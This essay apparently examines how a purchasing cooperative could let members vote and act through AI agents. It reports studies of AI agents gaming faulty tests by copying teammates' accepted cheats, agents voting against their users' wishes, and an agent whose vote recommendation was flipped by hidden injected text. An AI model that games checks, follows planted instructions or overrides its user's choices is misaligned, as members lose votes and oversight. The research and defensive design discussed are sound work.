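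In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier work, with each program marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Both groups had the same instructions, and nobody told them to copy their teammates.

Another experiment tested an AI agent as a reviewer that read each program before deciding whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it used the same model as the agents that cheated so readily in teams. Evidently, a model that can recognize a violation when reviewing can still commit it when trying to finish a task.

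The reviewer's decisions did much less to stop the cheating from spreading. Other agents could still see the cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 went on to cheat too. Vaid suggests that the record showed agents a working way to cheat as well as what the group seemed to allow. Removing rejected work from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. When the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate warned them about the faulty test and the rule. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%.

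The same thing could happen in Ana's cooperative if members' AI agents can read one another's past orders. Suppose the system limits each order to $5,000, and Ana's agent splits a $9,000 order in two to get around the limit. If the system accepts both halves, other agents may copy the method. Suspending Ana and her agent would leave the example in the order history, where it could influence the agents of members who had done nothing wrong. The cooperative would need to correct the history and repair the limit as well as penalize the pair.

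Replacing an agent might remove most of the bad habits it had picked up, provided that the new agent doesn't read the same history. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated.

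The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The other commercial models Vaid tested, all from OpenAI, became more likely to cheat. These results come from one kind of programming task, however, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

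None of the agents in these experiments had to watch a human or act against its own user. Before relying on an AI reviewer, the cooperative should test it on real orders, including some in which a member has told their agent to break the rules. The cooperative should also let the reviewer hold a suspicious order until a person has looked at it.

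## How would a pair vote?

An organization that gives each human-agent pair one vote still has to decide who casts it. Suppose Ana's cooperative votes on a motion to cap every order at $5,000. Ana supports the cap because of her $80,000 order. Her AI agent, whose goal is still to keep her shelves full, would vote against it.

The cooperative could have Ana cast the vote, with the agent only giving advice. It could let the agent cast the vote unless Ana overrules it before the deadline. Or it could count the vote only if both choose the same option.

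| Rule | Ana and the agent disagree | Ana does nothing | Someone hacks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana votes, the agent advises | Ana's choice counts | The pair casts no vote | Ana gets bad advice but can reject it |
| The agent votes unless overruled | Ana's choice counts if she acts in time | The agent's choice counts | The attacker's choice counts unless Ana notices |
| Both must agree | The pair casts no vote | The pair casts no vote | The attacker can block Ana's vote but can't cast one alone |

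Having Ana vote is the safest rule, but it saves her the least time, and busy members will miss votes. If the agent votes by default, busy members still take part, but the cooperative treats their silence as consent. That is reasonable only if agents know their members' views and members check what their agents do.

Requiring Ana and her agent to agree gives the agent, and whoever controls it, a veto over her vote. Suppose a motion needs the support of 51 of the 100 members, and 60 support it. An attacker who makes ten of the supporters' agents refuse can defeat the motion without casting a vote. An outage at the company that runs the agents could also defeat it.

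Under any of these rules, if the bylaws bar Ana from voting on her own expulsion, her agent can't vote on it either, because the two share one vote.

### Two owners of one share

Company law has long dealt with two holders of one vote, because two people can own a share together. Under the *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* (Irish Statute Book), the owner listed first in the register counted as the sole owner for voting. The company accepted that person's vote "without proof of the concurrence" of the others.

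Under section 286 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, if joint owners of a share both vote, the company counts only the vote of the one named first in its register. If that owner doesn't vote, the second owner's vote counts. A company can change this order in its articles, which are its basic internal rules.

Some other decisions require every joint owner to agree. All joint owners must sign to transfer a share to someone else, according to Vistra's *Joint shareholders Q and A*. Similarly, in communications with the company, all joint holders must agree to anything that requires the holder's agreement, according to Better Regulation's *Joint holders of shares or debentures*.

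Each of the cooperative's three options resembles one of these rules. Having Ana vote alone resembles the 1845 act. Having the agent vote unless she overrules it resembles section 286 with Ana's name first, and she could overrule it just by voting. Requiring both to agree resembles the rule for transfers.

Unlike a share's second owner, an AI agent has no stake in the organization. A co-owner has money in the share and may vote in their own interest, so a vote they cast alone still comes from one of the company's owners. Ana's agent could vote alone without any member having considered the motion. Requiring both owners to sign a transfer protects each from the other, but an agent has no property to protect. Requiring the agent's agreement could only help catch Ana's mistakes, and the cooperative could get most of that benefit by asking her to confirm her choice.

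An AI agent is more like a proxy, a person whom a member authorizes to vote for them. Section 286 also allows proxies. But members can question a human proxy about a surprising vote and expect that person to care about the answer. A bylaw that simply called the AI agent a proxy would therefore leave out part of what makes proxies trustworthy.

### Buterin's personal voting agents

The case for letting AI agents vote comes largely from DAOs, where few members vote. Average turnout in most DAOs is below 10–20%, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. In January 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote on X that people who have to make decisions every week participate eagerly for the first month and then lose interest. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026)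 reports that he wanted AI to reduce this fatigue by supporting human judgment, not by running everything.

In February, Buterin proposed giving each member a personal voting agent, a private language model that learns the member's preferences from their writing and past actions. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he thought ordinary delegation was not enough because people lose their influence once they hand their votes to a representative, and power collects in a small group of delegates.

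According to AMBCrypto, the agent would handle routine votes and alert its user only when something important came up. It would therefore have to judge what is important to that user. For Ana, a cap on orders could be the most important motion of the year, even though it might look like a minor change to the ordering system. The agent would also have to recognize when it didn't know her view. The cooperative could rely less on the agent's judgment by listing the motions on which the agent must always ask its user, such as expulsions, changes to the bylaws and spending above a set amount.

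An agent that knows Ana well enough to vote for her also holds a lot of private information. According to MEXC, Buterin suggested protecting it by running the agent in a sealed-off part of a processor, or by splitting the calculation among several computers so that none of them sees all the data. For the ballot, he suggested zero-knowledge proofs, which would let members prove they are entitled to vote without revealing their digital wallet or their choice. That secrecy would make it harder to bribe or threaten voters.

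Secrecy makes it harder for Ana to supervise her agent, though. She needs to check that it voted as she wanted, but if the system gives her proof, she can also show it to someone who is buying her vote. One solution is to let her replace the vote any time before the deadline. A buyer then can't be sure that the vote they saw is the one that counts, and Ana can still correct her agent.

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees that low turnout is a problem but would return the vote to the human and let AI agents only read information. The system would also seal all votes until 20:00 so that nobody could copy how others voted. Sealing the votes would be useful even if AI agents voted, because the agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied cheating when the record showed that it had been accepted.

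BeTrueCore's design doesn't solve the shortage of attention. It asks each participant for seven decisions a day, which could take up to two hours. It also weights votes by the supposed quality of people's ethical judgments, so members would not have equal votes. The design is only theoretical, and it was partly inspired by the contested idea that world events disturb random number generators. But the basic objection to Buterin's proposal doesn't depend on any of this. An agent that votes on Ana's behalf has to interpret her values and may get them wrong, while Ana can express them directly.

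### Do AI agents vote as their members would?

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, had a class of 30 students vote on ten real shareholder proposals without telling them how he would use their answers. Each student then spent a class session teaching an AI agent their views, and the agent voted on the same proposals. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew report in *Training AI to Govern for Us* that the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a cooperative that held 50 votes a year, an agent with that record would vote against its member's wishes 19 times.

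Two agents each matched all ten of their student's votes. One student had asked her agent for rapid questions on the topics where she would be hardest to predict. The other had told his agent to challenge his answers, so the session became a debate. These methods may work better than an ordinary questionnaire, but with two students and ten votes each, the result could be partly luck. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better.

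The class then put the agents in a simulated legislature. Each agent had 100 tokens to trade for votes on three divisive proposals, and the students could not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spent the tokens on issues he cared about more. Another voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Many agents paid others that were already voting their way.

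Hall and his co-authors conclude that an agent needs information about how its user would vote, how strongly the user holds each view, and what the user would trade away. Ana's cooperative could remove much of this need by banning agents from trading votes. It would still need to let members overrule their agents, an option the students did not have.

A much larger test seems to give a better result. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent read each proposal, the related forum discussion, the voting so far and market data, then chose an option. Its choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. The agent still matched the outcome 91.7% of the time when it had to choose before any discussion or voting.

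In these votes, the winning option received an average of 94% of the voting power. The agent's agreement with the outcome fell to 54.2% on the 156 close proposals, where the winner received no more than 60% and a few wrong votes could change the result.

Capponi and colleagues also measured how often the agent's vote matched the outcome, rather than a particular member's vote. They told the agent, which did not represent anyone, to choose whatever would maximize the organization's long-term growth. Suppose Ana votes for the winning option only 60% of the time. An agent that did so 92.5% of the time would vote differently from her on at least 32.5% of motions.

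Agreement also does not show that the decisions were good. Capponi and colleagues checked whether a DAO's token price rose after decisions the agent had endorsed. For three of the four types of proposal, it rose 46% to 52% of the time, about as often as it did after the voters' decisions.

Accuracy can also differ between members. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) finds that AI models predicted individual people's political choices more accurately for participants who were younger, liberal and college-educated. If the same were true in the cooperative, some members' votes would reflect their views better than others', even though each member has one vote. The cooperative could check for this by asking a sample of members to vote by hand on a few motions and comparing their votes with their agents' choices. It should report the results separately for different groups of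 members, because a good average could hide a group whose agents often choose wrongly.

### Motions that manipulate the agent

Before the class, Hall had built an AI agent to advise him on shareholder votes. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he describes giving it a proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for the same reasons he would have given. He then added text to the proposal that the model would read but a person would not see. The text made false claims about who supported the proposal, and the agent changed its recommendation to yes.

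Hall built a second agent that followed the principles of ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote. It agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real proposals, although small changes in its instructions noticeably altered the rate. This agent was harder to manipulate, but Hall changed its recommendation on one proposal by openly adding a section saying major investors supported the idea.

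These demonstrations used a few proposals, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed. Hall notes that current models often detect hidden text. But he took about ten minutes to find a way to change his own agent's recommendation, and an attacker can keep trying in private until something works.

A cooperative has some defenses that an individual voter lacks. It could require motions in plain text and have a staff member write a neutral summary for the agents to read. It could run each agent on several wordings of the same motion and alert the member if the answer changed, as Hall recommends. He also advises building agents that ignore claims about who supports a proposal and focus on what it would require.

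More broadly, he advises treating AI as one adviser among many and not letting it vote by itself. If Ana has to cast the vote, a manipulated agent can still mislead her, but she has a chance to notice that its advice doesn't match the motion.

### When members stay silent

A rule that lets the agent vote unless its member objects depends on members checking on their agents. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they do. The paper describes a public website where AI agents discuss issues for their users. Each agent interviews its user and records what it learns in a memory file. It then joins discussions on a schedule the user sets, writes an opinion for the user, and ranks possible joint statements. The system uses these rankings to choose a winner. If someone adds a statement later, the system puts it in the middle of each existing agent's ranking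 until that agent reconsiders.

Users can edit everything their agent does, and the system immediately recalculates the result. It also sends them a weekly email that highlights the action most likely to misrepresent them. Even so, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site revised one.

Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but some probably never looked, so it would be wrong to count them all as consenting. Low and Duys suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people don't check when the outcome won't change anything. Members of Ana's cooperative would have money at stake, so they might check more often.

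When a Habermolt user corrected their agent's memory, the change affected the agent's future opinions but not its existing ones. In the cooperative, a mistake about Ana's views could affect several motions before she found it, and by then the members might have acted on the results.

Event Horizon, a platform that ran voting agents in the Arbitrum DAO, replaced voters with software without clear permission. It had received support to increase human participation, with a target of 2,625 people, but attracted only about 10 to 15 voters per proposal. In *The mission*, Event Horizon explains that users lacked the time and energy to read the forums, follow the arguments and justify their votes for free. After the platform switched to AI agents, they cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal.

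The number of votes rose, but *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* notes that the community had never authorized this change. Someone formally challenged the change, and the community did not renew Event Horizon's one-year grant of voting power when it ended around September 2025.

Before the cooperative lets agents vote by default, it should put the rule to a vote of its human members and give it an end date. It should also report separately how many votes came from people and how many from agents that nobody had instructed. This matters most for a quorum, the minimum number of votes that makes a decision valid. If the quorum is 30, and 12 people and 60 uninstructed agents vote, the cooperative could pass a motion that only 12 members had considered. Counting only votes that a person cast or confirmed would prevent this.

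With 100 members and perhaps a few dozen motions a year, the cooperative can probably expect people to cast their own votes. Agents could explain the motions, remind members of deadlines and point out conflicts with members' earlier statements. Letting agents vote by default is easier to justify for frequent, minor decisions that the members can reverse.

### One hundred votes from a few models

Even if every agent tries to represent its own member, many agents may run on the same few AI models and make the same mistakes. Their votes would then provide less information than the same number of independent votes.

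Suppose the members vote on a question that has a right answer, such as whether a new supplier will deliver on time. Each voter may be wrong, but if their errors are independent, many cancel out. Fewer cancel as the correlation r between any two voters' errors rises. At r = 0, one voter's errors don't help you predict another's, and at r = 1, the voters always err together.

The average of n equally reliable voters has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of a single voter. For independent voters, the figure would be 1 / n. Comparing the two gives the effective number of independent votes:

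n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For example, 100 pairs with a correlation r of 0.2 have 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8, effective votes. Adding more pairs hardly helps because the number can never exceed 1 / r, or 5. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 100 independent voters is right about 97% of the time, but a majority of five is right only about 68% of the time.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine AI models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which left the nine models with about 2.2 effective votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the models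 erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (about 0.39) than between models from the same company (about 0.44). It also finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so although they make fewer mistakes, the ones that remain may be harder to outvote.

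*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a much higher correlation in forecasts. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 questions about whether an event would happen, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the actual outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no information. The figure therefore probably overstates how far the models share a particular bias.

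Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The illustration's 0.2 is therefore an ordinary figure for people, who read the same news and talk to each other. Applying the formula to 100 voters gives:

| Correlation | Source of the figure | Effective votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent voters | 100 |
| 0.1 | Low end of the human range in Spiro | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | Illustration | 4.8 |
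| 0.3 | High end of the human range in Spiro | 3.3 |
| 0.39 | AI models in Kohli | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | AI models in Spiro | 1.3 |

The last two rows are not predictions for the cooperative, because Kohli and Spiro gave every model the same question and no information about a particular person, whereas Ana's agent would know her views and her business. Knowing their users should make the agents' votes more varied, but perhaps not by much. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, respectively). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer records of their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

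The comparison is limited because only 33 of the opinions followed an interview, and similar wording does not necessarily mean correlated errors. But Low and colleagues think the model's tendencies may be replacing what the agent knows about its user. Low and Duys warn that if people never correct their agents, the agents end up reflecting the company that built the model. Interviewing members about each important motion would probably do more to preserve their differences than collecting longer profiles.

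Many votes have no right answer, and in those votes correlation is not necessarily a problem. If 90 members want lower fees, their agents should all vote for lower fees. The formula also doesn't make anyone's vote less valid. Correlation is a concern when the agreement comes from the model rather than the members, and the cooperative can detect this only by finding out what members think without their agents.

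Shared models also make manipulation more effective. Suppose 60 members cast their own votes on a motion, 25 for and 35 against. The other 40 members vote through agents that run on the same AI product, and those agents would have voted 15 for and 25 against. The motion would fail by 40 votes to 60. If hidden text in the motion makes all 40 agents vote yes, it passes by 65 to 35. An attacker would have to persuade many people one at a time to get the same result from human voters.

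Having members cast their own votes would restore some independence, but only if they don't simply follow their agents' advice. Spiro looked for this kind of influence on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the AI models' predictions, but mostly because both were moving towards the right answer. Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence beyond that.

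This is only weak reassurance, because the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The people on Metaculus were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Members of a purchasing cooperative might defer more. The cooperative could ask members to record a provisional choice before they see their agent's recommendation. It could then check how often members changed their minds, and whether users of the same agent product all shifted in the same direction.

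## How can one person be kept from forming many pairs?

Giving each pair one vote limits a member's influence only if that member can't register a second pair. Suppose Carl, another member of Ana's cooperative, registers 20 invented businesses, each with an invented owner and its own AI agent. Carl now controls 21 of 120 votes. The rule that agents add no votes doesn't stop him, because each agent is registered to a different owner.

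A person who forms many pairs is carrying out a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as several. The computer scientist John Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network can almost never rule out such attacks unless a central authority certifies who is who. A cooperative starts from a better position than an open website because whoever keeps its membership list is such an authority.

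One person used to be able to maintain only so many fake members, because they had to answer emails, place believable orders and remember to vote on behalf of each one. An AI agent can now do all of this, in a different style for each member.

### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

The number of agents on a site can be a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts, opened in late January 2026 and had 1.5 million agents within days. The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site didn't limit how fast people could register agents, so a short program could have added millions. It also couldn't check whether an "agent" was an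 AI or a person with a script.

Ordinary owners may have had fewer agents than the average of 88. The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All?* reports that Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, had registered about 500,000 of the agents, though Wiz's own account doesn't mention this. If he did, the remaining million agents average about 59 per owner. Even that average may be far from typical, because a few other people may have registered most of the rest. The count of 17,000 owners is also unreliable as a count of people, because the site identified owners by details such as email addresses and X accounts, and one person can have several of each.

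If Moltbook had held an election with one vote per agent, Nagli's reported registrations would have accounted for a third of the votes, compared with one in 17,000 if each owner had one vote.

However, counting owners would not have protected the site from theft. The exposed database contained every agent's secret keys, and Wiz found that an attacker could have used them to take over any account. Someone who steals 20 members' keys can cast 20 votes without creating any fake members. The cooperative therefore needs a quick way for members to cancel a stolen key and get a new one, preferably in person.

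### Caps, deposits and vouching

A cooperative that already counts people might also cap the number of AI agents each member can register, mainly to keep them to a number the member can watch. Microsoft's rules for sponsors apparently allow one person to answer for hundreds, which is more than anyone could supervise. A cap has no effect on voting when all of a member's agents share one vote, and Carl could get around it with the same invented names.

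Charging for each registration makes fake members more expensive, but it also favors people with money. If a vote costs $50, a rich member can buy more votes than a poor one. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer argues that a payment system alone can't fairly distribute scarce goods such as tickets, because AI agents with enough money can buy them all. The engineer's employer promotes the alternative, a proof that each buyer is a different human, but the argument is sound.

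A refundable deposit is easier on honest members because they get it back, but for the same reason it is a weak deterrent by itself. If Carl puts down $500 for each of his 20 invented businesses, he ties up $10,000, which at 5% interest costs him $500 a year. The deposits matter only if the cooperative has a real chance of finding the fakes and keeping the money.

*Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, describes Proof of Humanity, an online register of people. An applicant submits a video of themselves and a deposit, and at least one registered person must vouch for them. Anyone on the register then has several days to challenge the application. If an online court finds that the application broke the rules, the challenger takes the deposit. This gives people a reason to look for fakes, so the register doesn't have to depend on a few paid inspectors.

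Vouching becomes less reliable over time, because once Carl has one fake member on the register, that member can vouch for the next. AI-generated video also makes it harder to tell whether an applicant on a screen is real. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that people have exploited Proof of Humanity repeatedly, and that the organization behind it has moved away from one vote per person.

Ana's cooperative could make vouching much stronger than an anonymous website can. It could require two existing members to have visited the applicant's business, and suspend those members' right to vouch for a few years if the business turns out not to exist. With 100 members in one area, somebody will probably know whether there is a hardware store at the address.

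### How World's AgentKit works

Proof of personhood tries to establish that each registrant is a different person without asking anyone to vouch for them. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, photographs each person's irises with a device called the Orb. Everyone's irises are different, so the company can refuse to register the same person twice. In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, software that lets a registered person delegate their proof of personhood to AI agents, as Snow (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*.

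Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for AI agents, describes how the owner registers. Exa's *World AgentKit* explains the rest from the side of a search company that accepts the proof, and Worldcoin's *Using AgentKit as an Agent* gives the instructions for the AI agent. If Ana used it, the steps would be:

1. An Orb scans Ana's irises once. An app on her phone then lets her prove that she is a registered person.
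2. Ana uses the app to enter her agent's digital wallet in a public registry called AgentBook. The wallet includes a secret key that the agent can use to sign messages. The registry links the wallet to an anonymous number that stands for Ana.
3. The agent asks a website for a service. The website replies that it requires payment, but adds a short message for the agent to sign.
4. The agent signs the message with the wallet's key and sends it back. By default, it has five minutes to do so.
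5. The website checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds Ana's anonymous number.
6. The website checks how much Ana has already used. Exa gives each person 100 free requests a month for each of two services. If Ana has ten agents, they share the same 100.

World later opened AgentKit to individual users and demonstrated it by offering 500 hats, one per verified person. The users' AI agents found the online shop, applied a discount and completed the order. Running more agents did not entitle anyone to a second hat, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*.

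A cooperative could count votes in the same way. When an AI agent submits a vote, the system would look up the anonymous number behind it and accept only one vote per number. If Ana's ten agents all voted, the system would reject nine of the votes as duplicates. This would implement the rule of one vote per pair in software, without depending on a cap.

AgentKit is less useful when something goes wrong. The anonymous number shows that a person is behind the agent, but not who, so Ana's supplier couldn't use it to find her. AgentKit therefore provides less than what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. The cooperative would need its own list of which number belongs to which member.

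The proof also doesn't show whether Ana approved a particular order or vote. She verifies herself once and registers each wallet once, and from then on the agent can sign by itself. World's newer products check more often. In October 2026 the company announced that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital, were adopting its system. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the app uses the phone's camera to compare people on a Zoom call with their record from the Orb, and those who pass get a blue badge. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's tools for banks combine AI agent verification with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. The cooperative could ask for a camera check before important votes and let agents handle routine orders without one.

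### Credentials without a name, and delegation with one

World ID is one version of a broader idea called a personhood credential, which Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one digital credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same person, so it can recognize someone who comes back for a second vote, but two websites can't combine their records to track that person.

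The limit applies to each issuer separately. If the cooperative accepted credentials from three issuers, Carl could get one from each and register three times. Accepting only one issuer prevents this, but it excludes anyone that issuer rejects or can't reach.

Authenticated delegation serves a different purpose. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues that people need explicit ways to give AI agents authority, that others should be able to recognize these agents as AI, and that the system should enforce the limits people set. One example of such a delegation is the signed certificate, with a spending limit, that Ana's cooperative could require from each AI agent.

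The tools for this are still new. The Internet-Draft *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026) observes that existing identity systems can check software but keep no lasting record of the human who authorized it. The company Vouched has developed a way to add such a record to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. It has donated the design to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, the standards body that does not admit AI agents as members. The foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* says a service needs to know which AI agent is contacting it, who sent the agent, and whether that person authorized what the agent is trying to do.

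A signed delegation alone does not prevent Sybil attacks, because Carl could sign 21 delegations under 21 names. The supplier can't learn from a personhood credential whom to sue. An online organization of strangers would therefore need both. Ana's cooperative already has its members' names and addresses, so signed delegations are probably more useful to it than personhood credentials, provided it has checked that the names are real.

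### Privacy and exclusion

Iris scans carry a risk that passwords don't, because people can't change their irises after a leak. World says its encryption keeps it from reading the identities of the people it scans, and that outsiders can inspect its source code. Ohlhaver and colleagues explain that World keeps a code computed from the iris rather than the picture, although people could choose to let the company store the picture. They also quote a warning in World's technical paper that "determined actors" may deceive or break into an Orb.

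Consent can be doubtful even when the technology works. World attracted users by offering cryptocurrency for an iris scan, and someone who needs the money may not think much about the risks. Ohlhaver and colleagues add that a large identity system becomes hard to refuse, because people who stay out lose access to whatever depends on it. A member whose cooperative required a scan would face the same problem on a small scale, since declining would mean buying their supplies elsewhere.

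Every check also shuts out some people who are entitled to join. The nearest Orb may be hundreds of miles away, or a member may not own a suitable phone. A test that relies on pictures excludes blind people, and one held at the same moment worldwide will fall in the middle of the night for some people. A purchasing cooperative should therefore offer another route, such as showing an identity document to a staff member. This alternative must be about as strict as the main check, or Carl will use it for his invented businesses.

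An iris scan is probably excessive for 100 local businesses. The cooperative can compare business registrations, tax numbers and bank accounts, most of which it needs for billing anyway.

### Real people who lend their names

None of these checks catches a straw member, a real person who lends their name or credentials to someone else who controls the membership. Suppose Carl pays his neighbor Dora $50 to join. Dora owns a small business and has never registered before, so she would pass an iris scan, an identity check and a visit from two members. Carl then sets up an AI agent under her name and tells it how to vote.

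AI agents make this arrangement easier for both of them. Dora can register Carl's agent as hers and do nothing more if the system verifies people only once, as AgentKit does. Without an agent, she would have to vote every time, after reading the motions or waiting for Carl's instructions.

A secret ballot doesn't help here either. Carl's agent casts Dora's vote itself, so Carl doesn't need to trust her or see proof of how she voted.

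### What happened at Idena

The most detailed evidence on straw members comes from Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019 to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. Its users took a test instead of showing an identity document or scanning their eyes. Every one to three weeks, they all logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two orders, only one of which told a story that made sense. Because everyone took the test at once, a person could rarely pass it for two accounts, and very rarely for three.

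Ohlhaver and colleagues, who studied the network up to May 2022, found that the test kept out bots. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so such puzzles may no longer do so. Idena also made it hard to sell an account. It locked up 20% of everything an account earned, and withdrawing this money destroyed the account. The seller still knew the secret key, so a buyer could never be sure that the seller wouldn't withdraw the money after the sale.

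So people paid others to take the tests instead. Blockchain data showed groups of accounts sending their earnings to the same address at the same moment, which suggested that one operator held all their keys. In 2020 a Russian operator admitted finding more than 500 people who took the tests, or recruited others to do so, for payment in local currency. Some operators gave their recruits modified software that hid the keys from them. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators "puppeteers".

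In the period before the crisis, an account earned only about $2 to $14 for each round of tests, which took up to half an hour. The person who took the tests may have received much less. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator paying the Indonesian wage would spend $0.36 on half an hour of work and keep $1.64, even if the account earned only $2. One Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts, which would make about $2,300 a round at $1.64 each.

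Idena added a notice to the puzzles to warn the recruits, but it had little effect. In March 2021, Idena allowed people to delegate their accounts openly to a pool, partly to make the hidden groups visible. Pools then became cheaper to run and grew quickly. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts and the distribution of about 24% of the rewards.

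Pools with more than 15 accounts held about 61% of accounts but only 2.4% of votes, because the delegation rules gave each pool a single vote, however many accounts it contained. People who ran their own accounts held about 89% of votes, so they could vote for new rules that made puppeteering less profitable.

This rule resembles one vote per pair, and it seems to have protected Idena's decisions. But it worked because the operators cared more about money than votes. They declared their pools to save the cost of running each account separately, and gave up votes they had little use for. Carl wants Dora's membership only for the vote, so he would never declare that he controls it.

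It is also uncertain how many of the 40% were really puppets. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 largest pools and found signs in all of them that the operator held the members' keys, but operators could also hold the keys if people knowingly paid them to manage their accounts. Some operators said they were providing this service, and some recruits came back after learning what was going on. Ohlhaver and colleagues think puppeteering is more likely, because they found no advertisements for such a service and no customer complaints. Operators with about 14% of all accounts also confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. But the study did not examine 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of accounts, so the true share could be higher.

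### Would it happen in a cooperative?

Idena paid strangers all over the world for proving that they were human, so operators could recruit puppets wherever wages were lowest. Ana's cooperative pays nobody for joining. Its members run businesses in the same area, meet occasionally, and would notice if 40 new members never showed up. An operator in another country would find it much harder to fill the cooperative with puppets than to fill Idena.

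But people who know each other can also find straw members more easily. Carl can ask his wife, his brother and two employees instead of advertising. They may do it as a favor, and they are less likely than strangers to report him. The Idena study can't show how common this would be, because it treated groups of fewer than 15 accounts as "family" pools and did not investigate whether one relative was deciding for the others.

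The evidence that exposed Idena's operators suggests that a cooperative can learn more from payments than from votes. If the same bank account pays the fees of five members, or five AI agents run on one person's subscription, the cooperative has reason to ask why. Five members always voting alike is much weaker evidence, because agents that run on the same AI model may do so without anyone controlling them. Shared payments can also be innocent, for example when one accountant works for several small businesses.

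The best test may be to talk to members. Before an important vote, the cooperative could pick some at random and ask how they intend to vote and what their agents have ordered recently. Dora would struggle to answer. The cooperative could also let any member who turns up in person cancel all existing keys and take back their vote, which is the feature that made Idena's accounts hard to sell. Carl would then risk losing Dora's vote if she changed her mind.

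### When does a sham pair pay?

No check will catch every invented or straw member. The cooperative can still try to make them a bad investment. Let c be the price of a name, p the chance that the cooperative detects the sham pair, F the penalty and V the value of the extra vote. A sham pair does not pay if

c + p × F > V

Suppose the cooperative is choosing a supplier, and Carl will make $30,000 if it picks his cousin's firm. He expects a close result and thinks there is a 2% chance that one extra vote will decide it. An extra vote is then worth to him 0.02 × $30,000, or $600.

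A name might cost $30, which Ohlhaver and colleagues cite as an alleged black-market price for a World ID. If the cooperative detects 10% of sham pairs and fines Carl $5,000 for each, his expected cost is $30 + $500 = $530, so a sham pair is barely profitable. If it detects 20%, his expected cost rises to $1,030 and the pair is no longer profitable. The cooperative might reach 20% by visiting a fifth of its members before the vote, if a visit always exposed a sham.

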